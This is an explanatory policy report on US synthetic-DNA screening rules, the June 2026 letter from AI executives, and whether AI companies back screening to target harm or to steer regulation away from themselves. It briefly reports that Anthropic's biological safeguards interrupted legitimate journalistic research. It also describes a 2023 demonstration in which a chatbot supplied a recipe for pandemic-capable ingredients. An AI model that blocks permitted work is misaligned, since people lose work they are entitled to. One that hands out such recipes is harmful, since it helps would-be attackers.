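# AI companies' support for biosecurity rules and their opposition to broad frontier AI laws

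## DNA screening, frontier AI laws and the June 2026 letter

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA for dangerous sequences, and checking that the customer is legitimate, before shipping. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking US lawmakers to make screening compulsory. The duty would fall on DNA makers rather than AI developers. Several of the same AI companies have meanwhile opposed laws that put safety duties on AI developers. There are two main explanations for the contrast. On the targeting view, companies favor biosecurity rules over broad AI laws because the former are better aimed at the harm. On the diversion view, they back biosecurity rules because these place little burden on them and draw regulation away from them. The record differs between companies and has shifted since 2024, so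 neither view necessarily applies to all of them.

### How synthesis screening works

A biologist who needs a particular gene can design it on a computer and order it online. The order is a text file of letters that stand for nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. A supplier makes the DNA and mails it. Vaccine developers and basic researchers depend on this trade. Someone trying to rebuild a dangerous virus without a sample could also use it, and the supplier is the last party that could notice the attempt.

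The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, outlines the general screening process in a flow chart in *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024). When a DNA or RNA order arrives, the supplier or an outside contractor runs the sequence through software that compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a customer who wants a protein from the smallpox virus. The protein's genetic code is already public, so the customer could copy it into the order. The software should then flag a sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

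When screening flags an order, the supplier looks into the customer before deciding whether to make the DNA, because people who study a disease or develop vaccines against it have good reasons to order parts of the organism that causes it. Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, describes this follow-up in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier checks who the customer is, what institution they work for and what they plan to do with the material. It ships the DNA if the answers are satisfactory; otherwise it refuses the order and may alert the authorities, usually the FBI in the United States.

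The last step is to keep records of orders, because a customer can split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and order them separately. A supplier checking one piece at a time may miss the pattern, but investigators with access to the stored orders can reconstruct it later.

Much of the technical argument over screening rules is about the shortest piece of DNA that suppliers must check. Screening software examines an order in windows of a set number of nucleotides. If the minimum is 200 nucleotides, a customer could buy shorter fragments without any check and join them in a laboratory. Lowering the minimum to 50 makes this more laborious but not impossible.

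Benchtop synthesizers pose a separate problem because they make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, where no supplier sees the sequence. Regulators can ask the manufacturer to vet buyers or, more strictly, require the machine to obtain clearance for each job.

Gammack writes that screening costs suppliers money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down sales, while a competitor that skips it may win the business. He gives this as his reason for wanting a legal mandate, a reason that is commercial as well as public-spirited.

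### From voluntary code to federal policy

Concern about mail-order DNA long predates modern AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily. In 2009, leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. Gammack, whose industry built the arrangement, calls it useful but "largely an honor system." Members agreed on how a responsible company behaves and asked one another to comply. Suppliers outside the consortium could legally ship DNA without screening the order.

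Federal funding created the first real pressure to screen. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence started work on a national screening framework, which the White House science office released on April 29, 2024 and revised that September. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* explains that agencies funding life sciences research were to require grantees to spend the money only with suppliers and machine makers that followed the framework, with the first parts taking effect in April 2025. The government did not order anyone to screen, but suppliers that did not follow the framework would lose sales to these grantees.

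A supplier that did want it had to attest publicly, or to the customer and the funding agency, that it followed the framework; screen orders for sequences of concern; verify the legitimacy of anyone ordering such a sequence or buying a benchtop synthesizer; report orders that looked illegitimate; keep records; and protect its systems and data. The screening window was initially 200 nucleotides and was due to fall to 50 on October 13, 2026. The framework also included plans for suppliers to start checking across a customer's orders for short pieces that could be combined into something dangerous. In a guide for makers of benchtop machines, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) said screening records should be kept for at least three years.

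President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office in January 2025. On May 5, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research," which required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The deadline passed without a successor, and accounts of the framework's status in the meantime differ. According to ChinaTalk, the administration scrapped it. But Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, published on October 2, still treated the change due on October 13 as going ahead. He wrote that from that date suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, as well as those that resemble an entry on a government list. The guidance meant to make this workable had not appeared.

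The replacement came on November 5, 2026, in the form of the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The fullest account of it is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. They put its release 15 months past the executive order's deadline. Like its predecessor, NSTM-6 works through the buyer. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, including subrecipients, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers." To qualify, a supplier has to

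- run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has verified;
- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep its records for at least eight years.

Verification is the largest change. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. Now NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. The government can pursue violations under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding it. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and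 one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by the journal *Science*, puts the phase-in at 340 days. The biosecurity specialists it cites welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so fast. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but pointed out that a determined person could still order short fragments from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for synthesizers cover only new machines; manufacturers may offer to trade in or buy back older ones but are not required to.

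NSTM-6's largest gap, named in the title of NTI's article, is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has no duty to screen. The policy encourages applying its rules to all orders but has no means of enforcing this. A future president can also rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The mandate AI executives called for in June would go further than NSTM-6 by placing a legal duty to screen on every supplier, whoever the customer is.

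### The bills in Congress and the law in California

Two bills in Congress would partly close the gap. The more prominent is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026. Senator Tom Cotton (Republican of Arkansas) introduced it with Senator Amy Klobuchar (Democrat of Minnesota) on January 29, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It was still pending in mid-November.

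U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce write binding rules for "covered providers," which include anyone who synthesizes and sells synthetic nucleic acids. Providers would have to screen both orders and customers. The Commerce Department would work with other agencies to compile the list of dangerous sequences, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece in favor of the bill, says it covers every synthesis provider selling to US customers and includes audits and adversarial tests. The bill tracker PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* puts the maximum civil penalty at $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for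 an organization. It also says providers would have to support the detection of split orders, using methods that protect customers' privacy.

Cotton and Klobuchar's bill covers the federal government as well as suppliers. NIST would host a "sandbox" where companies and agencies could test biosecurity tools. The White House would have 90 days to assess how well federal biosecurity oversight works. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcome this schedule but call it ambitious. None of these summaries describes a duty on companies that train AI models.

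Less is on record about H.R. 10197, the newer bill. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), the bill was introduced on August 31, 2026, with the stated purpose of improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce," and is awaiting action in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI describes it as bipartisan and wants the sponsors of the two bills to merge them, with enactment early in the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027. That timing implies that NTI thinks the present Congress will probably not pass the legislation.

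California has already enacted its version, Assembly Bill 1864 by Assemblymember Marc Berman, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), forbids suppliers to make synthetic DNA in California, or sell it to a customer there, unless they adhere to the 2024 federal framework and post a public statement that they do. Makers of benchtop synthesizers face the same condition. Every "should" in the framework is now a requirement for California suppliers. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues. Customers who are not suppliers or manufacturers have no duties under the law.

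AB 1864 was the state's third attempt. A 2020 bill died in committee, and Newsom vetoed another in 2021, partly over its funding and partly because he questioned whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best way to handle an international problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026), the staff analysis for a June 23 hearing, recorded no opposition to the bill, and the Assembly gave it final approval in August, 77 to 0.

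California legislators tied the law to the September 2024 version of the framework, and no federal successor will count unless they amend the law. Five weeks after Newsom signed it, the White House replaced that framework. Suppliers in California must therefore follow the old framework, and those that also want federally funded customers will have to follow NSTM-6 as well. The two sets of requirements should become more similar in October 2027, when the old framework's 50-nucleotide threshold starts to apply in California, a year after the date set in the framework. The state law is broader in scope, though, because it applies whether or not the buyer takes federal money.

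### What a broad frontier AI law requires

The laws that AI companies have fought over apply at an earlier stage than DNA screening. They cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Legislators usually define these companies by training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model), cost or revenue. A broad frontier AI law requires them to address several kinds of severe harm. Typically, a developer must write a safety plan describing how it tests for these harms and what it will do if it finds them, publish some form of that plan, and report serious incidents to a public authority. Some bills also require outside audits. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024), was an early and much-disputed example, and New York's RAISE Act is a later one.

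Frontier AI laws address catastrophic harms, meaning mass casualties or very costly damage. These normally include help with CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and large cyberattacks, and in some laws also models acting outside their developer's control. Biological weapons therefore fall under both frontier AI laws and DNA screening laws, but at different stages. Suppose a person with little training uses a chatbot to plan the reconstruction of a virus and then orders the DNA. Under a frontier AI law, the developer should already have assessed the model's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person could do without it, and put matching safeguards in place. Under a screening law, the supplier has to catch the order. A legislature can pass either law or both.

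There is a separate dispute over whether states may keep passing such laws. Preemption means a federal law overriding state law. Congress can write a federal standard as a floor, which lets states demand more, or as a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules. If Congress enacted a screening law, California could keep any part of AB 1864 that requires more of suppliers if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. The choice matters more for AI because states have written most of the American rules aimed at frontier developers, so a ceiling with few federal requirements would remove duties without replacing them.

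The Constitution limits state laws even where Congress has not legislated. Courts read the commerce clause as barring states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. The California committee's staff concluded that AB 1864 seemed to comply because it treats suppliers inside and outside the state alike.

### The text of the letter

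The open letter appeared late on the evening of June 3, 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Two Washington think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, organized it. The full text and list of names are in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

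The signatories want Congress to act "this session" to make screening mandatory in the United States for synthetic nucleic acids and the equipment that makes them. Before shipping, suppliers and machine makers would screen orders for sequences of concern and verify that customers are legitimate. They would also record orders and sequence data so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check, "including when individual sequences would not raise concern in isolation." The signatories applaud the legislation under way but do not name a bill. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation connected the letter to S. 3741 in an interview for *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Wentzel called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial."

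Every duty proposed in the letter would apply to companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it. The signatories neither propose nor oppose duties for AI developers, such as testing a model's biological knowledge or limiting who may use it. They describe themselves as people "with a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy" and say nothing more on the subject. A signature is therefore evidence only of support for regulating DNA suppliers. OpenAI's and Google's views on frontier AI laws have to be inferred from what each company did when such laws were under consideration.

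The letter's wording on the danger is more careful than some of the headlines that followed. The signatories state that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties. The California committee's analysis cites a similar result from a 2025 preprint, in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of expert virologists at troubleshooting complex protocols. But answering questions well does not show that a model could enable a novice to make a pathogen, and the signatories concede that the evidence on present-day threats is "genuinely mixed." They base their case on the trend, citing "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode.

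They also argue that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI," since scientists and governments have recognized the risk for decades. This probably explains how the organizers gathered signatories who disagree so much about AI. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology* and a well-known skeptic of claims that AI will soon transform society, signed alongside executives who expect that transformation within years. But if screening would be worth requiring even without AI, a company's support for it is weak evidence of how the company thinks society should govern AI.

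To get "a consistent national standard rather than a patchwork of conflicting laws," the signatories write, states "should also consider implementing requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines." The passage appears to invite states to legislate, oddly using the complaint people usually make when they want states to stop. The signatories may have meant that states copying the same federal template would end up with matching laws. AB 1864, which the California Assembly had passed 78 to 0 and which was then before the state Senate, roughly followed that model. Not every signatory was comfortable with the idea. Gammack, who signed for Ansa, praised California for acting but warned that differing state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around. The passage nonetheless puts the heads of several AI companies on record as open to state action on DNA screening, which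 can be compared with their companies' positions on state AI laws.

### Who signed, and who did not

People signed under their own names and job titles, and seniority varied a good deal between companies.

| Company | Signatories on the June 4 list |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive; Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer; Boaz Barak, researcher; from the OpenAI Foundation, Wojciech Zaremba, also a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jacob Trefethen |
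| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind; Pushmeet Kohli, chief scientist of Google Cloud and a vice president at Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft |
| Meta | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer |

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the letter. The signatories from Google, Microsoft and Meta run AI or science operations within much larger businesses, and the chief executives of those businesses, Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg, did not sign. Their absence is little evidence that they disagree with the letter, but Wang's signature alone is not enough to show that Meta supports mandatory screening.

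The list the foundation published on June 4 includes no one from xAI, Amazon or Nvidia, all of which develop large AI models. The reason could be an objection, slow legal review, or that nobody asked them, so their absence doesn't show whether they are supporters or opponents.

Signatories from the DNA industry included Emily Leproust, chief executive of Twist Bioscience, and three of her colleagues, one of whom, James Diggans, chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Three leaders of Ansa and the chief technology officer of ATUM, another supplier, also signed. The AI executives were therefore urging regulation that these signatories from the DNA industry also supported. Their firms already screen, and a mandate would impose the same costs on competitors that do not.

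Anthropic also supports a specific bill, AB 1864. The committee analysis for the June 23 hearing lists the company as a supporter, alongside medical and nursing associations and several advocacy groups, but lists no other frontier developer. Anthropic endorsed the bill no later than three weeks after the letter was published. The bill would create an enforceable state law with daily fines, though DNA suppliers would be the ones to pay them.

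## The case that companies are targeting the right harm at the right point

The targeting view predates the June 2026 letter, and some of its supporters have never worked for an AI company. Dean Ball, a policy writer, set it out in 2024 while he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. *What Good AI Policy Looks Like*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, attacked SB 1047, California's broad frontier AI bill, and praised the Biden administration's new screening framework. Ball wrote that AI made biological attacks a more pressing worry, but that governments should respond at "almost every part of the production chain other than AI." He later advised the Trump White House on AI, and he signed the letter as a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organize it.

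According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta, OpenAI and several industry associations opposed SB 1047, complaining that it would regulate how developers build models rather than the harms people cause by using them.

Other signatories wanted strict AI laws. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, backed SB 1047, as Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends ‘highly reasonable’ SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* (2024) reported. So did Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology has campaigned for years for tighter rules on technology companies. A signature doesn't prove why someone signed, because the letter was open to people who want no duties on AI developers, people who want many, and executives hoping to draw legislators' attention away from their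 companies. Ball's record does show that someone without a developer's financial interests can consistently hold the targeting view, though companies may have other reasons for adopting it.

### The physical checkpoint

The central argument for the targeting view has three premises:

- A design for a virus harms nobody until someone makes the virus.
- Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA or RNA.
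- Relatively few companies sell gene-length DNA, and they can see what each customer has ordered.

If these claims are true, a check at the point of sale works whether the customer's plan came from a commercial chatbot, a freely downloadable model or a textbook.

Ball defended the first premise by comparing making bioweapons to cooking. ChatGPT can list the steps for an elaborate hare dish, he argued, but reading them does not enable anyone to cook it. He told a reader of Hyperdimensional that an AI model that can "make bioweapons" is "not a coherent concept," because the hard part is manufacturing.

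The best support for the other two premises comes from the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). The institute's researchers and their partners spent several months assessing more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA synthesis. Restricting the specialized mice used in coronavirus research, for example, would only push an attacker toward a different pathogen. An order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about the buyer's intentions, whereas a DNA order can show that someone wants pieces of smallpox. The market is also small, with about 200 companies worldwide selling gene-length DNA, roughly 70 percent of them in the United States, China and the European Union. The institute co-organized the letter and published the guide alongside it, as advocacy as well as research.

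Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach the same conclusion by arguing that safeguards inside AI models cannot be the main defense. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful but ordinary tool, comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email, for example, doesn't reveal whether the user is marketing a product or stealing passwords. Training models to refuse bad requests has proved "extremely brittle," and they expect it to stay that way. They conclude that the main defenses should be "downstream," where attackers put the model's output to use, such as spam filters and browser warnings for email fraud, and checks "at the procurement and screening stages" for biology.

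ChinaTalk adds that a DNA supplier's check still works after a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Users can then run the model on their own machines without the developer's safety filters.

Critics can reply that an attacker needs only one careless supplier to get past the checkpoint. The Institute for Progress disputes this with an analogy to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Fewer than 2 percent of cars carried one in cities that adopted it, but car theft fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars had it. The institute and Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, also modeled an attacker's choices. In their model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 percent added almost no protection, but protection improved quickly once the share passed 50 or 60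 percent. The institute set its target at 80 percent.

That result depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, so the institute warns against publishing lists of those that do. The current rules don't fit this advice well. California's AB 1864 makes suppliers post a public statement of compliance, and the new federal policy divides suppliers into certified and uncertified. A national mandate would largely solve this problem, because attackers would have to assume that any American supplier might be screening. The LoJack reply is therefore more convincing for the law the signatories want than for the current mix of state and federal rules.

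### Marginal risk and the case for having both

The main objection to the targeting view is that a state can regulate both DNA synthesis and AI developers, as California now does, so even a perfect DNA checkpoint would not be a reason to leave developers unregulated. One of Ball's readers, who worked for a small AI company in California, told him that biological manufacturing should be regulated more aggressively, but that the models should be regulated too. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, finds that model safeguards are mostly voluntary and that DNA screening is not binding on the whole private market.

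The case for DNA screening supports leaving developers alone only if duties on developers would add too little safety to justify their cost. That claim usually rests on marginal risk, the danger an AI system adds beyond what a person could already do with search engines, textbooks and expert help. If the added danger is small, restricting the system achieves little. Using anthrax as an example, Ball argued that someone with the resources to buy all the necessary equipment "probably does not need GPT-n to tell them how to do it."

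Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the research and concluded that the AI systems then available posed no immediate biological risk. They also found the studies immature, which makes the conclusion less reassuring. Kapoor is a co-author. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI developer Cohere, is another, so the review is not wholly independent of the industry. According to the paper, existing safeguards against biological attack already center on laboratories, materials and synthesis. Screening would extend that approach, while duties on AI models would start a new one.

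*How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a demonstration that supports both sides. In spring 2023, Casagrande took a dozen test tubes into the White House in a box. They held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Supporters of screening can argue that the ingredients should be harder to get, while supporters of developer duties can argue that the chatbot should not have given out the recipe.

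It is also awkward for anyone who signed the letter to argue that AI models pose little marginal risk. The signatories call a screening mandate urgent because of the trend in AI capabilities. If that trend makes screening urgent, it also increases the marginal risk of AI models, which strengthens the case for putting duties on the companies that train them. An executive could answer that the danger is still in the future, but a screening mandate is also a precaution against future danger.

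Ball, Kapoor and Narayanan have a better reply, which does not require the risk to be small. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever legislators do. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. Restricting the leading companies would therefore delay the spread only briefly. A longer delay would require licenses for new models and limits on open ones, and defenders would lose access to useful tools while determined attackers found substitutes.

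The value of a few extra months is a matter of judgment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. The Institute for Progress also wants to give defenders time, by delaying bad actors' access to the most dangerous AI capabilities, and calls mandatory screening one part of a broader set of defenses. These supporters of screening object to burdensome controls on who may release or use a model, but they don't claim that developers should have no duties.

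### Costs, harmless uses and immature tests

A second argument is that legislators should prefer rules whose burden they can estimate and that barely affect legitimate users. The letter's signatories say screening meets this standard, calling it "one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures available." On this view, duties on general-purpose models fail it, because the same model has millions of harmless uses and nobody has a dependable test for the dangerous ones.

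The estimated benefits of screening exceed its costs. Free software is available for checking sequences. Checking customers costs more, but the Institute for Progress cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer while matching or exceeding human accuracy. It also cites British research estimating that mandatory screening would avoid £3.50 in pandemic losses for every £1 spent. That estimate necessarily depends on guesses about how likely a pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one.

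Ball compared the burden SB 1047 would place on AI models to a ban on manufacturing any computer that someone could use to do very bad things. In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he asked whether the bill would cover someone using GPT-4 to write a phishing email against a wastewater treatment plant. In a small real example of the burden on harmless users, ChinaTalk complained that Anthropic's biological safeguards kept switching users to weaker models, which interfered with research for an article about DNA screening.

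The other half of the complaint is about tests. A commentary in Lawfare criticized New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, for requiring an annual outside inspection against "extensive and ambiguous development standards." If experts cannot agree on how to measure a model's contribution to a biological attack, an auditor may end up certifying only that the paperwork is in order.

Some of this criticism concerned provisions that legislators dropped or that critics had misread. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents of SB 1047 had misdescribed how certain of safety a developer had to be, what the perjury clause meant and which developers the bill covered. A reader pointed out to Ball that legislators had dropped the "hazardous capability" language he attacked. The revised bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and excluded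 harms caused by information publicly available elsewhere. Ball agreed that the bill had "been improved a great deal" but still opposed it, citing unclear safety standards, unpredictable liability and the powers of a proposed state agency.

The cost argument is weakest against laws that mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Senator Scott Wiener's office. These provisions don't block harmless uses or depend on a mature test of biological danger. Ball told the Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was "a good idea in general for the industry." Narayanan and Kapoor call transparency "unconditionally helpful" and list auditing among the measures that people on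 both sides of the AI debate can support. A company that opposes disclosure duties cannot cite these writers in support, although it can fairly object to how a particular bill defines those duties.

Support for screening is also hard to reconcile with the principle that governments should regulate harmful use and leave the underlying technology alone. A start-up founder who supported SB 1047 disputed that principle in the Los Angeles Times (2024), arguing that using a biological weapon is already illegal and that the law lacked a way to prevent the harm beforehand. Screening is also meant to prevent harm beforehand. It puts a duty on the seller of a general-purpose material that nearly all customers use innocently, and the Institute for Progress knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan say a government intervention needs more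 justification when it aims to prevent harms that have not yet occurred, and when it burdens people who are not directly responsible for them. Mandatory screening does both to some extent.

The two cases can still differ in how much the seller can see. A DNA order contains the sequence itself, which may match a known pathogen. A chatbot question is often ambiguous, and an attacker can break a plan into innocent-looking steps. But customers can split DNA orders too, and some questions about handling viruses are more revealing than a request for a persuasive email. This difference of degree is a reason to put the first check at DNA suppliers, but it doesn't show that AI developers can detect nothing useful.

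### Federal responsibility for mass-casualty weapons

Companies have also argued that the federal government should make the rules, because weapons capable of mass casualties threaten the whole country and the federal government has the relevant expertise. They say state regulators would compete with it for scarce specialists and might impose conflicting requirements. OpenAI (2024) took this position in opposing SB 1047, writing that CBRN risks are "best managed by the federal government." *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) likewise argued that the federal government should set the rules for AI models themselves.

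Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, agreed that congressional action would be ideal but said Congress had not acted. Maryland state senator Hester and cognitive scientist Marcus later called states "the only actors currently positioned to lead." Ball answered in an opinion piece for *The Hill* that federal inaction was deliberate. A bipartisan Senate plan had favored applying existing laws to particular uses of AI, and Ball inferred that federal policymakers had chosen not to regulate models for fear of harming innovation. That is a reasonable defense of Congress, but it changes the argument, because if federal policymakers have decided against regulating models, leaving the matter to them means not regulating models.

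National security specialists don't all draw the same conclusion either. Weber once ran the Pentagon's defenses against these weapons and still supported a state bill. Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* proposes that Congress set a minimum standard for national security risks and leave states free to go further.

The June letter makes the federal argument harder to apply consistently. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the company's 2024 letter to Wiener. In 2026 he signed an appeal that invited states to consider their own DNA screening requirements, which address biological weapons just as directly. The two positions can be reconciled, since the 2026 signatories asked states to build on existing federal and industry guidelines, whereas SB 1047 would have created new safety duties and a new state body. But Kwon's position would then allow states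 to regulate biological risks when they follow a federal template. The objection to state AI laws would depend on AI having no such template, and a company that sincerely makes that objection should want Congress to write one with binding duties for developers.

### What can pass

The last, tactical argument is that Congress could enact screening while disputes over AI continue, because screening has support from both parties, AI companies, biosecurity specialists and much of the DNA industry. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he hoped the show of agreement would help the Cotton-Klobuchar bill move forward. Christine Wormuth, head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explained her signature by calling mandatory screening a "practical, effective solution," without giving a view on AI laws. Presidents from both parties have already backed screening,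 since Biden and Trump both tied federal research money to it, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*.

A company might back screening and stay away from a broader bill simply because it expects only screening to succeed. That would explain where the company spends its effort, but not why it would actively oppose the broader bill.

Agreement has not produced quick results either. A federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that government-funded researchers buy only from DNA suppliers that screen, but according to Asimov Press, the government took 18 years to act. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that measures to strengthen society's defenses need legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by executive action. They prefer the defensive measures even though they do not think these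 are politically easier.

States, meanwhile, have passed broad AI laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, which later co-organized the letter, opposed California's SB 1047 but acknowledged in *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* that the bill had "sailed through" the state Senate almost unanimously. Newsom vetoed it. By September 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had frontier AI safety laws, and the lawmakers who wrote them appear together in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Congress has passed neither a screening mandate nor a comparable AI law, so the claim that screening would pass more easily there is still a prediction.

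Companies can also influence which bills are likely to pass. A bill is easier to pass when the largest firms in the field do not lobby against it, and AI developers have little reason to lobby against duties that fall on DNA suppliers. Wormuth and Wentzel can treat political feasibility as a fact to plan around, but a company that has helped block a broader bill cannot use it to justify its own choices, because it is partly the result of those choices.

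## The case that companies are directing regulation away from themselves

People who hold the diversion view think self-interest explains why several AI companies back rules for DNA suppliers but have fought rules for AI developers. Signing the June letter required almost no sacrifice from an AI company. It made the company look willing to accept regulation, and it gave legislators who worry about AI and bioweapons something to pass that leaves AI developers alone.

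The strongest version of this view accepts that screening may be good policy and that executives may sincerely want it, but holds that companies still choose which rules to support according to who would have to comply. Strong evidence for this would be a company that backs screening but opposes every bill that addresses the same danger by regulating AI developers.

Much of the support for this view comes from people discussing AI policy in general or other bills. Their arguments apply to DNA screening better on some points than on others.

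### How an AI company could gain

The most direct gain for AI companies is that another industry pays to comply. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with AI policy experts about corporate influence. A policy executive at a European think tank worried that companies would get lawmakers to exempt the developers of general-purpose models from requirements and place these on the businesses that deploy the models. An AI ethics researcher summed up companies' response to questions about police or military uses of AI as "you should regulate it away from us because that's not our thing." A screening law moves the duty even further from developers, to companies that neither build nor deploy AI models.

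*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to worry about rules that don't cover the developer. In its model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, one company builds a general-purpose AI system, and specialist companies adapt it for particular fields. A weak standard that binds only the specialists can leave the technology less safe than no standard would. Suitable standards for both sides do better than regulating one side or neither. This is only an analogy for DNA screening, because DNA suppliers do not adapt AI models. The result would carry over if AI developers relaxed their own biological safeguards because they expected suppliers to catch dangerous orders.

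Signing the letter can also improve a company's reputation. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies take part in policy debates "to look good." Quiroz-Gutierrez's article about the letter ran under a headline that the AI chief executives had "set aside their rivalry to warn Congress," which is flattering coverage for companies whose products are part of the danger. Citing news reports, Wei and colleagues add that many companies that publicly support regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private. If that is true of a signatory, the letter lets it show support for regulation without having to accept any.

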